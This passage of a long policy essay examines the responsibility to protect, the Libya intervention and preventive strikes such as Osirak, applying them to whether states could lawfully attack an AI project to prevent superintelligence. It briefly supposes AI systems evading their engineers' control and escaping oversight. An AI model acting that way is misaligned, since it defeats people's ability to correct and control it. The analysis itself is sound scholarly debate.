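*Just cause* requires large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing, "actual or apprehended". The deaths need not be deliberate and may result from a government's neglect, or from a natural disaster that it cannot or will not deal with. Racial discrimination, mass imprisonment of opponents and military coups may call for sanctions but do not meet this threshold. The commissioners allowed outsiders to act before the killing starts, given "clear evidence of likely large scale killing", because outsiders would otherwise have to wait for a genocide to begin before they could stop it.

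An intervention must also pass four precautionary tests. *Right intention* means that its main purpose is to halt or avert human suffering. Interveners may have other motives, but overthrowing a government is not in itself a legitimate aim. The commissioners treated joint action, regional support and the support of the people at risk as signs of good faith. *Last resort* means that interveners have reasonable grounds to think peaceful measures would fail, though they need not have tried every one. *Proportional means* limits force to the smallest scale, shortest duration and lowest intensity needed to protect people. *Reasonable prospects* means that force has a fair chance of ending the suffering and is unlikely to do more harm than inaction.

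*Right authority* concerns who may authorize an intervention. The commissioners thought no body was better suited to this than the Security Council, and wanted interveners always to ask it first. They urged the permanent members not to veto a humanitarian intervention that had majority support unless their own vital interests were at stake. If the Council refused or stalled, the General Assembly could consider the matter in emergency session, or a regional organization could act within its own area and seek the Council's approval afterwards. The commissioners also warned that if the Council failed to act in a "conscience-shocking" case, concerned states might not rule out acting by other means. They did not endorse such action, and admitted that some of them had wanted to allow more scope for it and others less.

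### What governments accepted in 2005

At the UN World Summit in September 2005, governments adopted a much narrower version in two paragraphs of the final document. In paragraph 138, each state accepts that it must protect its people from four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and ethnic cleansing. In paragraph 139, governments promise to help one another do this by peaceful means. They also declare themselves "prepared to take collective action", through the Security Council and "on a case-by-case basis", if peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities are "manifestly failing" to protect people from those crimes.

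They kept the central idea that sovereignty carries responsibilities, but they dropped neglect and natural disasters as grounds for intervention. They replaced "unwilling or unable" with "manifestly failing", which is probably harder to show. They also dropped the five tests other than right authority, the advice on the veto, and the alternatives to the Council. The phrase "case by case" leaves the Council free to do nothing. *Whither the Responsibility to Protect*, an assessment of the summit by the political scientist Alex Bellamy, records critics' view that the declaration would make little practical difference to the people in most danger.

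Governments have still not agreed on criteria for using force, and *Revisiting the "Responsibility to Protect"* argues that they will never agree on criteria precise enough to guide a decision. *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Moral Minimum*, from the New Lines Institute, describes the 2005 bargain as a licence to protect more people combined with a "procedural leash".

That limit was deliberate. In *R2P in the UN 2005 Reform Summit Document* (Opinio Juris, 2009), a lawyer who had followed the negotiations closely wrote that the parties thought they were confining force to the Council. His account is more convincing because he would have welcomed a reading of the Charter that let other bodies act.

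Four years after the summit, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon set out how the UN should apply the two paragraphs. *Implementing the responsibility to protect* (United Nations, 2009) divides the doctrine into three "pillars". The first is each state's duty to protect its own population. The second is the commitment of other states to help it do so, for example by training police or strengthening courts. The third is a timely collective response, which need not be military, when a state manifestly fails to protect its population. Ban's example was Kenya, where outside mediation helped stop the killing after the disputed election of December 2007. The pillars are not steps that lead automatically to force.

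None of this created a new legal right to use force. The two paragraphs belong to a General Assembly resolution, and the UN's own account, *About the Responsibility to Protect*, describes them as a political commitment based on legal duties that states already had. The Council could authorize force under Chapter VII before 2005 and still can, but individual states gained no new power to use force. In 2026 Just Security made the same point about American threats against Iran, saying that the responsibility to protect does not add a third lawful ground for force to the two in the Charter.

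A minority of lawyers disagree. Lee (2014), in *The Law of War and the Responsibility to Protect Civilians*, argued that customary law had long let states use force abroad to save their own nationals from mass killing, and that the new doctrine extended this right to protecting the nationals of any state. But even Lee limited the right to cases where the host state initiates the killing. He would require self-defence or the Council's authorization for an attack on a government that merely possessed weapons of mass destruction, and on that view an attack on an AI project would be no easier to justify.

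### Should the list be longer?

Dangerous AI development does not fit any of the four crimes in the 2005 text. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Crimes against humanity require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, war crimes happen only in armed conflict, and ethnic cleansing means forcing a group out of an area. Engineers who train a model that later escapes their control have committed none of these crimes, however reckless they were. A government that planned to exterminate a minority with an obedient superintelligence would be preparing one of these crimes, but the same would be true if it planned to use any other weapon.

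The 2001 report could cover dangerous AI more easily. Its threshold for intervention includes deaths caused by a government's neglect, and the commissioners saw no basic moral difference between a government that endangers people and one that fails to act while someone else endangers them. A government that let a company build something likely to kill everyone would be failing its citizens as badly as one that let a militia massacre them.

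The best argument for extending the responsibility to protect to AI is that the doctrine is meant to prevent mass death, and the cause makes little difference to the victims. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) give this argument some legal support in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that states already have an international duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely that is. They derive this duty from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delaying action against irreversible harm.

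Their argument, however, is about each state's duty to regulate, which corresponds to the first pillar. Someone who wants to bomb a state for neglecting that duty needs a further argument, and precaution is a poor basis for it because war can also do irreversible harm.

The best argument against extending the doctrine is that governments agreed to it because the list of crimes was short. The Group of 77, which had rejected any right of humanitarian intervention in 2000, joined the consensus five years later on a text that named four crimes and left the decision to the Council. Ban warned that stretching the doctrine to HIV/AIDS, climate change or natural disasters "would undermine the 2005 consensus". He said this even though AIDS alone had killed tens of millions of people by then.

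Ban also wrote that the list would stay at four "until Member States decide otherwise", so governments could add dangerous AI if they wished. They would probably gain little, because the Security Council can already declare an AI project a threat to the peace without calling it a failure to protect. A longer list might embarrass a reluctant Council into acting sooner. Otherwise, it would mainly help governments that wanted to justify attacking without the Council's approval.

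### The "duty to prevent"

Less than a year after the invasion of Iraq, the American foreign-policy scholars Feinstein and Slaughter (2004) proposed a similar extension to weapons of mass destruction in *A Duty to Prevent*. Under this "corollary" to the responsibility to protect, states would have a collective duty to stop governments "without internal checks on their power" from acquiring or using such weapons. Feinstein and Slaughter argued that mass murder causes the same loss of life whether a regime executes its victims over time or vaporizes them in an instant. They also wanted states to act early, because a nuclear programme is far harder to undo than to prevent.

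Most of the measures they proposed were peaceful, and they borrowed the 2001 precautions for the use of force. But they were more permissive about who could authorize it. If the Council was paralysed, states could turn to the regional organization closest to the threat, then to another such as NATO, and finally, after trying these in good faith, act in a coalition or alone.

In a talk to American international lawyers that April, *Uneasy Bedfellows* (Evans, 2004), Evans warned that the responsibility to protect might be "strangled at birth" if people saw it as in harmony with the proposal, which claimed to extend it. He objected that Feinstein and Slaughter targeted types of regime instead of what regimes did, demanded too little proof, and were too ready to bypass the Council. He also denied that the weapons case followed from the humanitarian one. He argued that the Charter offers little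 basis for intervening against atrocities inside a country, but already has rules on self-defence and international threats, which Feinstein and Slaughter were simply loosening.

Evans was protecting his own commission's work, and nobody can know what governments would have done if they had received the two ideas together. But the 2005 summit suggests that he judged their mood correctly. Governments accepted the responsibility to protect, but RFE/RL (2005) reported that they could not agree on how to approach nuclear proliferation, which is a closer parallel to AI than genocide is.

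A duty to prevent dangerous AI would also need a criterion other than "internal checks", because whether humans lose control of a system depends on its engineering, and a company in a democracy could lose control as easily as a ministry in a dictatorship. Feinstein and Slaughter exempted China on practical grounds while including North Korea. For AI, that exemption would cover one of the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.

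Yudkowsky's proposed ban avoids Evans's objection about types of regime, since it would forbid the same conduct everywhere. Deterrence by sabotage conflicts with another of Evans's principles, that an attacker needs more multilateral support when the threat is less imminent or the evidence for it is weaker. An anonymous saboteur acting alone, years before any attack, would have no multilateral support.

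### Did the doctrine lead to war on Iran?

In January 2026 Iranian forces killed thousands of protesters, after President Trump had promised that the United States would "come to their rescue" if protesters were killed. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *How Good Intentions Helped Pave Trump's Road to Iran* (Taub, 2026), a *New York Times* essay, traced part of the justification for the attack to the responsibility to protect. Taub accepted that few people believed Trump cared about human rights. She argued that the attempt to create a humanitarian exception had weakened the rules on force, and that leaders could now exploit this, as Vladimir Putin had done in Ukraine. She quoted the political scientist Kate Cronin-Furman on "zombie norms", which no longer restrain anyone but remain useful in speeches.

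The philosopher Peter Singer and Savita Pawnday, who directs an organization that promotes the responsibility to protect, denied on 26 March that the doctrine had opened a loophole. *The Responsibility to Protect and the War Against Iran* (Singer and Pawnday, 2026) responds to "a recent essay in The New York Times" without naming it, but the date and argument match Taub's. Singer and Pawnday argued that the doctrine covers only four crimes and requires the Council's approval for force. They also said the Trump administration had justified the strikes as self-defence, not on human rights grounds. In their view, the charge might have seemed plausible just after the Libyan war of 2011, but the real problem since then had been too little collective action as atrocities continued in Gaza, Sudan and Myanmar.

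Singer and Pawnday are right about the law and about the formal American case. In its letter to the Security Council, the United States invoked Article 51, but Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, found no legal basis for the attack in the letter (*An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, 2026). However, Singer and Pawnday overstate the absence of humanitarian language. In *The Ethics of Intervention in Iran*, Pattison observes that American politicians did use it, and argues that the war had even weaker humanitarian grounds than the invasion of Iraq. Bell adds in *Washington Invoked Iran's Human Rights Abuses to Justify War* (2026) that the administration then neglected human rights in the peace negotiations.

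The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Singer and Pawnday defend what governments agreed in 2005, while Taub describes what people have come to find acceptable, which careful wording cannot control. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post claimed that Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu were putting the responsibility to protect into practice, probably without meaning to. That a commentator invoked the doctrine for leaders who had not relied on it is some evidence for Taub, but it does not show that the war would have been less likely if the doctrine had never existed.

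Evans rejected any comparison with the "illegal but legitimate" war over Kosovo. In a March 2026 article on the website of the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, he wrote that NATO's governments had at least accepted that they needed an exceptional reason to break the law. Trump had told the *New York Times* in January that he didn't need international law.

### The six tests and the two AI cases

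If governments set aside the 2005 list and applied the 2001 tests to an attack on an AI project, the result would depend heavily on the target.

Just cause is uncertain in both the weak-state case and the great-power case. "Apprehended" loss of life could include deaths from a superintelligence that does not yet exist. But the commissioners also required clear evidence that the harm is "imminently likely", so a general forecast that superintelligence would be dangerous is not enough. A project's own test results might provide such evidence if they showed its systems evading control just as engineers were handing the research over to them.

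Members of an AI treaty could show right intention in using force against a weak state if they had closed their own prohibited projects and the state's neighbours supported the action. The United States and China would find it much harder to show right intention against each other, because each would gain a lead by wrecking the other's project. An attacker whose real fear is domination by its rival is acting mainly to protect its own position, so it fails the test even if that fear is reasonable.

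A weak state probably has to import its chips, so outsiders can cut off supplies, impose sanctions, or offer it AI services in return for inspections. Force becomes a last resort only if these measures fail or the state already has all the chips it needs. A great power could hardly claim to have exhausted diplomacy if it was running a similar project and had not offered to stop it.

Proportional means is the easiest test to pass while the model is still in training. NATO's pilots had to look for soldiers scattered among villages, but a data centre is a single building, perhaps far from any town, and sabotage might disable it without killing anyone. A finished model is a set of files that people can copy, and attackers who had to hunt for the copies might end up occupying the country. An attack is therefore more likely to be proportionate if it comes early, when there is the least evidence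 of a just cause.

The prospects of success are reasonable in the weak-state case, as long as similar projects are not continuing elsewhere, but not in the great-power case. The commissioners wrote that the reasonable-prospects test would probably rule out military action against any permanent member of the Security Council, even if the action passed all the other tests, because it was hard to imagine avoiding a major conflict or achieving the original aim. They said the same of other major powers. The reasoning also applies to a small country with nuclear weapons, such as North Korea.

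Yudkowsky's answer is that even a serious risk of nuclear war might be worth taking if the alternative is human extinction. The test compares the results of acting with the results of doing nothing, and the commissioners were weighing a great-power war against a massacre in one country. His logic is sound, but it depends on the strike removing most of the danger. Suppose a government thinks the worldwide risk of extinction from AI is 10 per cent, and that bombing one Chinese project would lower it only to 8 per cent because other projects would continue. If the strike has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, the government is accepting a five-point risk of nuclear war to reduce the risk of extinction by two points. It would have to regard extinction as more than two and a half times as bad as nuclear war. Many people who care about future generations do, but those who live where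 the missiles would land may not.

The figures would be better if every other project had already stopped, or if the attacker used sabotage that was unlikely to provoke retaliation. But China and the United States have the money and engineers to rebuild, and a government that had lost one data centre would have strong reason to hide and fortify the next. A strike that delayed development by a year but left both countries racing in secret would not avert the harm.

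The requirement of right authority also cannot be met when the target is a great power, because the target can veto Security Council authorization. The commissioners' alternatives offer little help. The General Assembly can recommend force but cannot compel anyone to accept it, and no regional organization covers both the United States and China. An AI treaty would not count as a regional organization, so its members would have no special standing to attack a weak state that had not joined. They would need Security Council authorization, which the governments that wanted to intervene in Libya obtained in March 2011.

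## How did the Libya intervention outgrow its mandate?

On 17 March 2011 the Security Council authorized force to protect Libyan civilians from their own government. Seven months later that government had fallen, and rebels had captured and killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, after NATO aircraft hit his convoy. NATO had the Council's permission to use force, which it had lacked over Kosovo, but several governments that had let the resolution pass came to believe that NATO had abused it.

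### Two resolutions in three weeks

Protests against Gaddafi, who had ruled since 1969, broke out in mid-February in Benghazi, Libya's second city, and became an armed revolt within days. Gaddafi promised on television to hunt down his opponents house by house. On 26 February the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of Gaddafi and members of his family, and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. The Council was acting under Article 41 of the Charter, which covers only measures short of force (*In Swift, Decisive Action, Security Council Imposes Tough Measures on Libyan Regime*, United Nations press release, 2011).

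Gaddafi's troops retook one rebel town after another, and by mid-March they were close to Benghazi, a city of about 700,000 people. The Arab League asked for a no-fly zone on 12 March. On 17 March Gaddafi said on the radio that his troops were coming that night and would show no mercy to anyone who resisted, but would spare those who laid down their weapons. That evening, at a 55-minute Security Council meeting, the French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, said there might be "only a matter of hours" left.

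Resolution 1973 passed with ten votes in favour, one more than it needed, and none against. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. South Africa, Nigeria and Gabon voted in favour, and the resolution would have failed if two of them had abstained. The resolution, reproduced in full in *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (United Nations, 2011), let states take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack, "including Benghazi", and to enforce a ban on flights. It ruled out "a foreign occupation force of any form". States taking part had to inform the Secretary-General at once of what they did, and he had to report to the Council within a week and then every month.

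The resolution set no end date and did not define when civilians would be safe. The Russian representative, Vitaly Churkin, complained that nobody had explained who would enforce it or what limits the engagement would have. India's representative objected that the Council was acting on very little clear information, before its own envoy had reported. Brazil's representative warned that the measures went beyond the Arab League's request and might harm the people they were meant to protect. Russia and China could have vetoed the text, so they cannot claim that its vagueness surprised them. But they had also heard its supporters stress that the only objective was to protect civilians.

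### From Benghazi to Sirte

On 19 March French aircraft destroyed armoured vehicles outside Benghazi, and American and British forces fired more than a hundred cruise missiles at Libya's air defences. Gaddafi's troops fell back. The Foreign Affairs Committee of the British House of Commons, which investigated the war in 2015 and 2016, observed that if the aim was to protect Benghazi, the coalition had achieved it in less than 24 hours.

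The bombing continued, and NATO took command at the end of March. President Obama had just told Americans that it would be a mistake to broaden the mission to regime change. In mid-April, Obama, British Prime Minister David Cameron and French President Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint newspaper article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO had to keep operating as long as he was in power. Because the campaign could then end only when Gaddafi left, it was in practice a campaign to remove him.

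That same month an African Union delegation brought a ceasefire plan to Tripoli and Benghazi. Gaddafi accepted it, but the rebels refused because it would have left him in office, and NATO did not press them to reconsider. Western governments had some reason to distrust Gaddafi, since he had announced a ceasefire on 18 March and his forces had kept attacking.

Meanwhile the interveners found new ways to help the rebels. Britain, France and Italy sent military advisers. France dropped weapons by parachute, and Qatar covertly deployed hundreds of troops. Governments that armed the rebels could point to a phrase in Resolution 1973 that authorized protective measures "notwithstanding" the arms embargo. Tripoli fell in August. NATO then bombed government forces in Sirte, Gaddafi's home town, although it was unclear which civilians those forces were threatening. On 20 October, NATO aircraft hit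 Gaddafi's convoy as it tried to escape from Sirte. The Council ended the authorization on 31 October.

Nobody had asked the Council to approve the larger aim. A dissatisfied majority could not have stopped the campaign either, because withdrawing the authorization would have required a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed. The reporting duties kept the Council informed but gave it no control over the campaign. General David Richards, then head of the British armed forces, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that he had tried to build checkpoints into the campaign so that politics could "reassert itself", but the campaign did not stop at any of them.

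Libyans held an election in July 2012 and chose a moderate coalition, but the militias that had won the war would not disarm. Some of them drove 30,000 mostly black residents out of the town of Tawergha. In 2014 the country split between rival governments and went back to civil war. Jeangène Vilmer (2016), in *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya*, counted three governments, dozens of armed groups and between 4,000 and 6,000 Islamic State fighters. Gaddafi's former soldiers carried their weapons home to Mali and started a rebellion there, which jihadists soon took over.

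The ban on occupation, which had reassured the Council, also meant that no outside force was there to keep order. Britain offered to train up to 2,000 Libyan soldiers. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, the first 328 arrived at a barracks in Cambridgeshire in June 2014, but the government ended the course early after disciplinary problems that affected people living nearby.

### Did the war save lives?

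The American political scientist Alan Kuperman made the best-known attempt to measure the intervention's effect, comparing the actual war with how he thought it would have gone without NATO. In mid-March the government had regained most of the country and the rebels were retreating towards Egypt, so he assumed that the fighting would have ended within days, about six weeks after it began. In a lecture at Oxford, *NATO Intervention in Libya* (Kuperman, 2012), he added up the deaths city by city to that point and reached about 1,000, including soldiers and rebels. He put the toll with intervention at 8,000 to 30,000. His journal article the next year, *A Model Humanitarian Intervention?* (Kuperman, 2013), concluded that NATO had made the war about six times longer and seven to ten times deadlier.

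Kuperman also denied that a massacre was coming. His policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Lessons from Libya*, points out that Gaddafi's forces had not carried out a bloodbath in the towns they recaptured before NATO arrived. Early press reports claimed more than 2,000 deaths in Benghazi, but Human Rights Watch later documented only 233 in the whole country for those days. The toll stood at 233 when Libya's deputy ambassador to the UN defected and warned of "genocide", according to MERIP's *Libya's Lessons* (2012). In Misrata, the city with the heaviest early fighting, only 30 of the 949 people wounded in the first seven weeks were women or children, which Kuperman took as proof that the army was aiming at fighters.

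The Misrata figures prove less than he thought. NATO was bombing for nearly three of those seven weeks, and the rebels still held the city at the end, so the figures cannot show what the army would have done after a victory. The small share of women and children does not rule out a massacre either, because almost all the victims at Srebrenica were men and boys. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2012 that Gaddafi's forces had committed crimes against humanity.

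Still, Kuperman attributes at least 7,000 additional deaths to the intervention. By that estimate, anyone who argues that NATO saved lives overall has to assume that a government victory would have killed more than 7,000 people, or about one in every hundred inhabitants of Benghazi. Gaddafi's guards had shot some 1,200 inmates at Abu Salim prison in 1996, but in every town he had recaptured, his forces had killed far fewer than 7,000 people.

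His supporters and critics disagree mainly about what would have followed the fall of Benghazi. The National Interest's *Don't Blame NATO for Libya* objects that his result holds only under the most optimistic assumption, since Benghazi was the centre of the revolt and Gaddafi was not known for forgiving rebels. Brookings' *Everyone says the Libya intervention was a failure. They're wrong* compares the outcome with the most likely alternative, not an imagined stable democracy. Some defenders of the intervention expected a war on the scale of Syria's without it. The Cato Institute's *No, Libya Intervention Wasn't Humanitarian Success* replies that if the rebels had held out, people would probably have kept dying at the 2011 rate, about a fifth of Syria's annual toll.

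Most of the people in Kuperman's death toll were probably fighters, so counting only civilians changes the comparison. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, reviewed 212 incidents for the war's tenth anniversary and found that all sides had killed at least 1,142 civilians and perhaps 3,400, though it thought the true total was significantly higher. If only civilian deaths count, preventing a much smaller massacre would have been enough to justify the war. But many of the fighters were civilians who had taken up arms that spring, and a humanitarian intervener can hardly ignore their deaths.

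In September 2016 the Foreign Affairs Committee largely sided with the sceptics. It found that the government had taken parts of Gaddafi's rhetoric at face value without checking them against his conduct, and had missed the strength of Islamists among the rebels. The Daily Monitor's *British government defends its role in Libya campaign* reports that the committee thought British strategy rested on "erroneous assumptions and an incomplete understanding of the evidence". The committee concluded that by the summer of 2011 a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into a policy of regime change. The National's *The imperfect nature of the UK’s Libya report* (2016) argued that the committee's report underestimated the danger Gaddafi posed.

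The government replied that its action had "undoubtedly" saved lives, because Gaddafi was unpredictable and had the means and motive to carry out his threats. It also denied that the mission had changed and, according to Middle East Eye, called attacks on military sites "entirely appropriate" once Gaddafi had failed to observe a ceasefire. In *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (WiredGov, 2016), the committee's chairman, Crispin Blunt, accepted that the policy began with a desire to protect people, but did not accept that ministers had understood where it would lead.

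Other defenders admit that NATO helped to overthrow Gaddafi and say it had no choice. Brookings objects that critics never explain how anyone could have protected civilians while Gaddafi was waging war on them. This argument is better than the official one but contradicts it. If protecting civilians always required regime change, the governments that promised the Council a purely protective mission either had not thought the mission through or were hiding what they knew.

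A more limited intervention also had a precedent. After 1991, American and British aircraft kept Saddam Hussein's forces away from Iraq's Kurds while he remained in power in Baghdad. They had to patrol for twelve years, and a similar arrangement might have divided Libya too. NATO's members may have been right to prefer a quicker end, but they should have put that choice to the Council. The danger to Benghazi in March justifies the strikes that saved the city, but not the separate decision to wage the seven-month campaign that followed.

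### Syria, and Brazil's proposal

On 4 October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a UN Security Council resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters. Vitaly Churkin, Russia's ambassador, told the Council that it could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. The two countries vetoed further drafts on Syria in February and July 2012.

Scholars disagree about how much Libya had to do with this. Justin Morris, a British specialist on the UN, argued that NATO's conduct had hardened opposition to action over Syria. Alex Bellamy was more doubtful. Russia had other reasons to oppose action, since Syria bought its weapons and hosted a Russian naval base, and both Russia and China had vetoed resolutions on Myanmar and Zimbabwe years before the Libyan war. The Foreign Office, which was defending its own record, told the committee that Resolution 1973 had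 not significantly affected the Council's decisions in general, but that opponents of action over Syria had added it to their arguments.

The other members' votes on Syria are better evidence of Libya's effect than Russia's speeches. Brazil, India and South Africa were not allies of the Syrian government, yet all three abstained in October. South Africa had voted for Resolution 1973 and had asked states to respect its "letter and spirit". By February the killing was worse, and the new draft stated that nothing in it authorized force. India and South Africa voted in favour (Brazil had left the Council), as did every other member except Russia and China. Distrust over Libya had made these governments cautious, and the explicit limit helped to win the votes of those still on the Council. It did not change Russia's vote, which suggests that Libya gave Moscow a respectable argument for a veto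 it might well have cast anyway.

Brazil tried to repair the damage in November 2011 with a paper on "responsibility while protecting". In it, Brazil asked states to exhaust peaceful means before using force, to keep any use of force within the letter and spirit of the mandate, and to cause no more harm than they were authorized to prevent. It also wanted the Council to monitor how states interpreted its resolutions and hold them to account. Western governments objected to the strict requirement to exhaust peaceful means first, which might have forced outsiders to wait while people died, and Brazil soon softened it. By 2013, Brazil had largely stopped promoting the idea.

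Monitoring would have shown earlier that the Libya campaign was exceeding its mandate, but Western states could still have vetoed any resolution to stop it. In *Ethics, Technology & War* (Sagan, 2016), Jennifer Welsh, a former UN special adviser on the responsibility to protect, suggested the stronger remedy of combining reporting with "sunset clauses" that would trigger regular reviews. If such a clause also made the authorization expire, the interveners would need nine Security Council votes and no veto from Russia or China to renew it. But a ruler like Gaddafi might then hold out until the deadline.

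### The weapons Libya gave up

In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Gaddafi agreed to abandon his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American aircraft flew the most sensitive nuclear equipment to Tennessee. Washington lifted most of its sanctions and later restored full diplomatic relations. Officials held Libya up as an example to other governments.

Three days after the bombing began, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament deal had been a trick to leave the country defenceless before an attack. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, drew much the same conclusion that week. In 2018 John Bolton, then the American national security adviser, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea's disarmament, and the North Koreans threatened to cancel a planned summit with President Trump.

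North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so the Libya intervention did not cause it to build them. Gaddafi's programme was still years away from producing a weapon when he agreed to give it up in 2003. NATO's members had not planned that agreement as a trap, since nobody foresaw the revolt. But a government deciding whether to disarm cares less about the other side's current intentions than about what it might do eight years later, after a change of leaders or an uprising. North Korea reasonably saw Libya as evidence of that risk.

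### A mandate to stop one AI project

In the weak-state case, the Council could authorize much less than it did in Libya. It could permit states only to disable one named data centre, which aircraft or saboteurs could do in a night. Protecting civilians has no such clear end point, so a supporter of force could fairly say that Libya is a poor comparison.

The day after the intervention, the government would still have engineers who knew how to do the work, and perhaps chips in a warehouse or copies of a partly trained model on other machines. If the interveners' purpose was to prevent superintelligence, they would have good reason to demand a list of every advanced chip in the country. If they doubted the list, they would want inspectors in ports and universities, and then some control over what researchers could work on. A government that refused would come to seem like the real source of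 the danger. Welsh describes the same pressure on humanitarian interveners, who are urged to deal with the "deeper" cause in case the threat returns when they leave.

The public case for using force would add to that pressure. Kuperman observes that interveners demonize a regime to win support for a war and then find it hard to accept any settlement that leaves the regime in place. Ministers who had told voters that a foreign government was endangering everyone on Earth would also struggle to accept a settlement that let it keep its computers.

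Drafters of an AI treaty can limit this by writing restrictions and expiry dates into the mandate, but a narrow strike cannot achieve as much as a broad one. Permission to take all necessary measures to prevent the development of superintelligence would cover every one of these steps and have no obvious end. If the mandate only allowed destroying equipment at one address, it would exclude all of them, but the strike might delay development by only a few months.

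The mission is least likely to grow where a country cannot make its own chips. One strike might be enough there if other states used export controls to keep the country from replacing the chips it lost. That would not work against a great power with its own chip industry. Deterrence by sabotage has no mandate, so each rival would decide for itself whether the last operation had gone far enough.

If a mission grew into regime change, the aftermath could be worse than the original danger. As many as 15,000 of Gaddafi's shoulder-launched missiles were still unaccounted for in 2012. Someone could carry a finished AI model out of a collapsing state on a few hard drives, and whoever took it might be less careful than the government that built it.

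Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to leave data centres unfortified and open to inspection, which is sensible only for a government that trusts its rivals to attack nothing else. Even before any attack, a government that remembered Libya might regard a register of its chips as a target list, and prefer to spread the chips among small sites, put them underground or seek a nuclear-armed ally. The largest clusters are hard to hide, so their owners would be more likely to fortify them. Hiding or fortifying the chips would make inspection harder and a limited strike less likely to succeed. Several governments have already faced a similar choice, after their enemies bombed their nuclear reactors.

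## What is the record of preventive attacks on dangerous technology?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. The Israeli government said it had acted to stop Iraq from making nuclear weapons and using them on Israeli cities.

In Kosovo and Libya, the interveners could point to people who had already been killed. An attack on a nuclear programme is a closer parallel to an attack on an AI project, because in both cases the attacker destroys equipment to prevent a harm that may be years away and may never come. Governments have attacked nuclear programmes often enough to show roughly what other states will accept and whether such attacks work. Some gave no explanation, and those that did usually claimed self-defence.

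### How close must the danger be?

Many states accept self-defence against an imminent attack, within limits like those of the *Caroline* test, though the International Court of Justice has never ruled on the point. A much smaller group would let a state strike at a danger that is not imminent if the state's survival were at stake. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, quoted by Middle East Eye, says most international lawyers find that position "legally untenable".

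Lawyers who want more room for early action usually try to broaden the meaning of "imminent". Nicholas Tsagourias, who defends Israel's 2025 attack on Iran in *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025), draws on two British attempts to do this. The factors in the Chatham House Principles include how grave the threatened attack is, whether the adversary can carry it out, and the risk of a mistaken assessment. The Bethlehem Principles add how probable the attack is and whether the defender will have a later chance to stop it with less harm.

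These factors lead to the "last window of opportunity" argument, which holds that a state may strike when delay would leave it unable to defend itself, even if the enemy's attack is months away. The American lawyer Michael Schmitt set three conditions: the adversary can attack, it has decided to attack, and the defender must act now or lose its chance. The argument is clearly strong when the threat is nuclear, because a small country might not survive the first strike. Tsagourias writes that international law "is not a suicide pact", borrowing an old line about the American constitution.

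In *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025), the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller shows how easily the conditions can be loosened. In 2022 Schmitt condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine as at best preventive, and insisted that an adversary must have the capability to attack. Three years later, when Israel bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapon, Schmitt thought it reasonable to consider the likelihood that Iran would soon acquire one. Heller asks whether "soon" means a week or a year, and how high the likelihood must be.

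Heller also counts the governments on each side. Britain, the United States and Australia have endorsed the test, and Israel has used its language. He contrasts them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, who declared in 2019 that nobody should reinterpret Article 51. Their declaration does not name the test, but states that require an attack to be under way can hardly accept a test that leaves out timing.

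Most lawyers reject self-defence against distant threats because a state's future intentions are hard to judge years ahead and easy to misrepresent. Allowing it would also justify too many attacks. If India could bomb Pakistan for what it might do in five years, Pakistan could cite India's bombers as a reason to strike first.

A rival's nearly finished superintelligence would satisfy Schmitt's last condition better than the other two. Waiting might well be fatal, but the rival would not yet have the weapon and might never decide to use it. The self-defence argument fits loss of control even less well, because engineers who lose control of a system have not decided to attack anyone. Self-defence is therefore easier to claim against a government that wants to dominate others than against a reckless one, although the reckless one may be the greater danger to humanity.

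In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard propose letting AI systems authorize force against threats that are not imminent, arguing that machines could calculate the consequences of such threats far ahead. They call their conclusion controversial and accept that current law does not generally allow it. The proposal would be of little use against superintelligence, because nobody knows how to forecast its behaviour.

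### Osirak, 1981

Israel's ambassador told the Security Council that his country had exercised its inherent right of self-defence in attacking the Osirak reactor. The Israeli government said it had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Lawyers named this kind of reasoning the "last-window" argument some twenty years later.

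The Council rejected it unanimously. Resolution 487 condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, declared Iraq entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to international inspection. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while Israel had done neither. The United States voted for the resolution after ensuring it contained no sanctions. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained that Israel had failed to exhaust peaceful means, which left open whether a strike might have been lawful after those means were exhausted.

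For years many people considered the Osirak raid a success because Iraq never built a bomb. Using new Iraqi sources, the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, explains that Iraq had meant to use the reactor to gain know-how, not to produce plutonium for weapons. Dan Reiter, an American political scientist, had already argued that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that France would probably have cut off its fuel if Iraq had tried.

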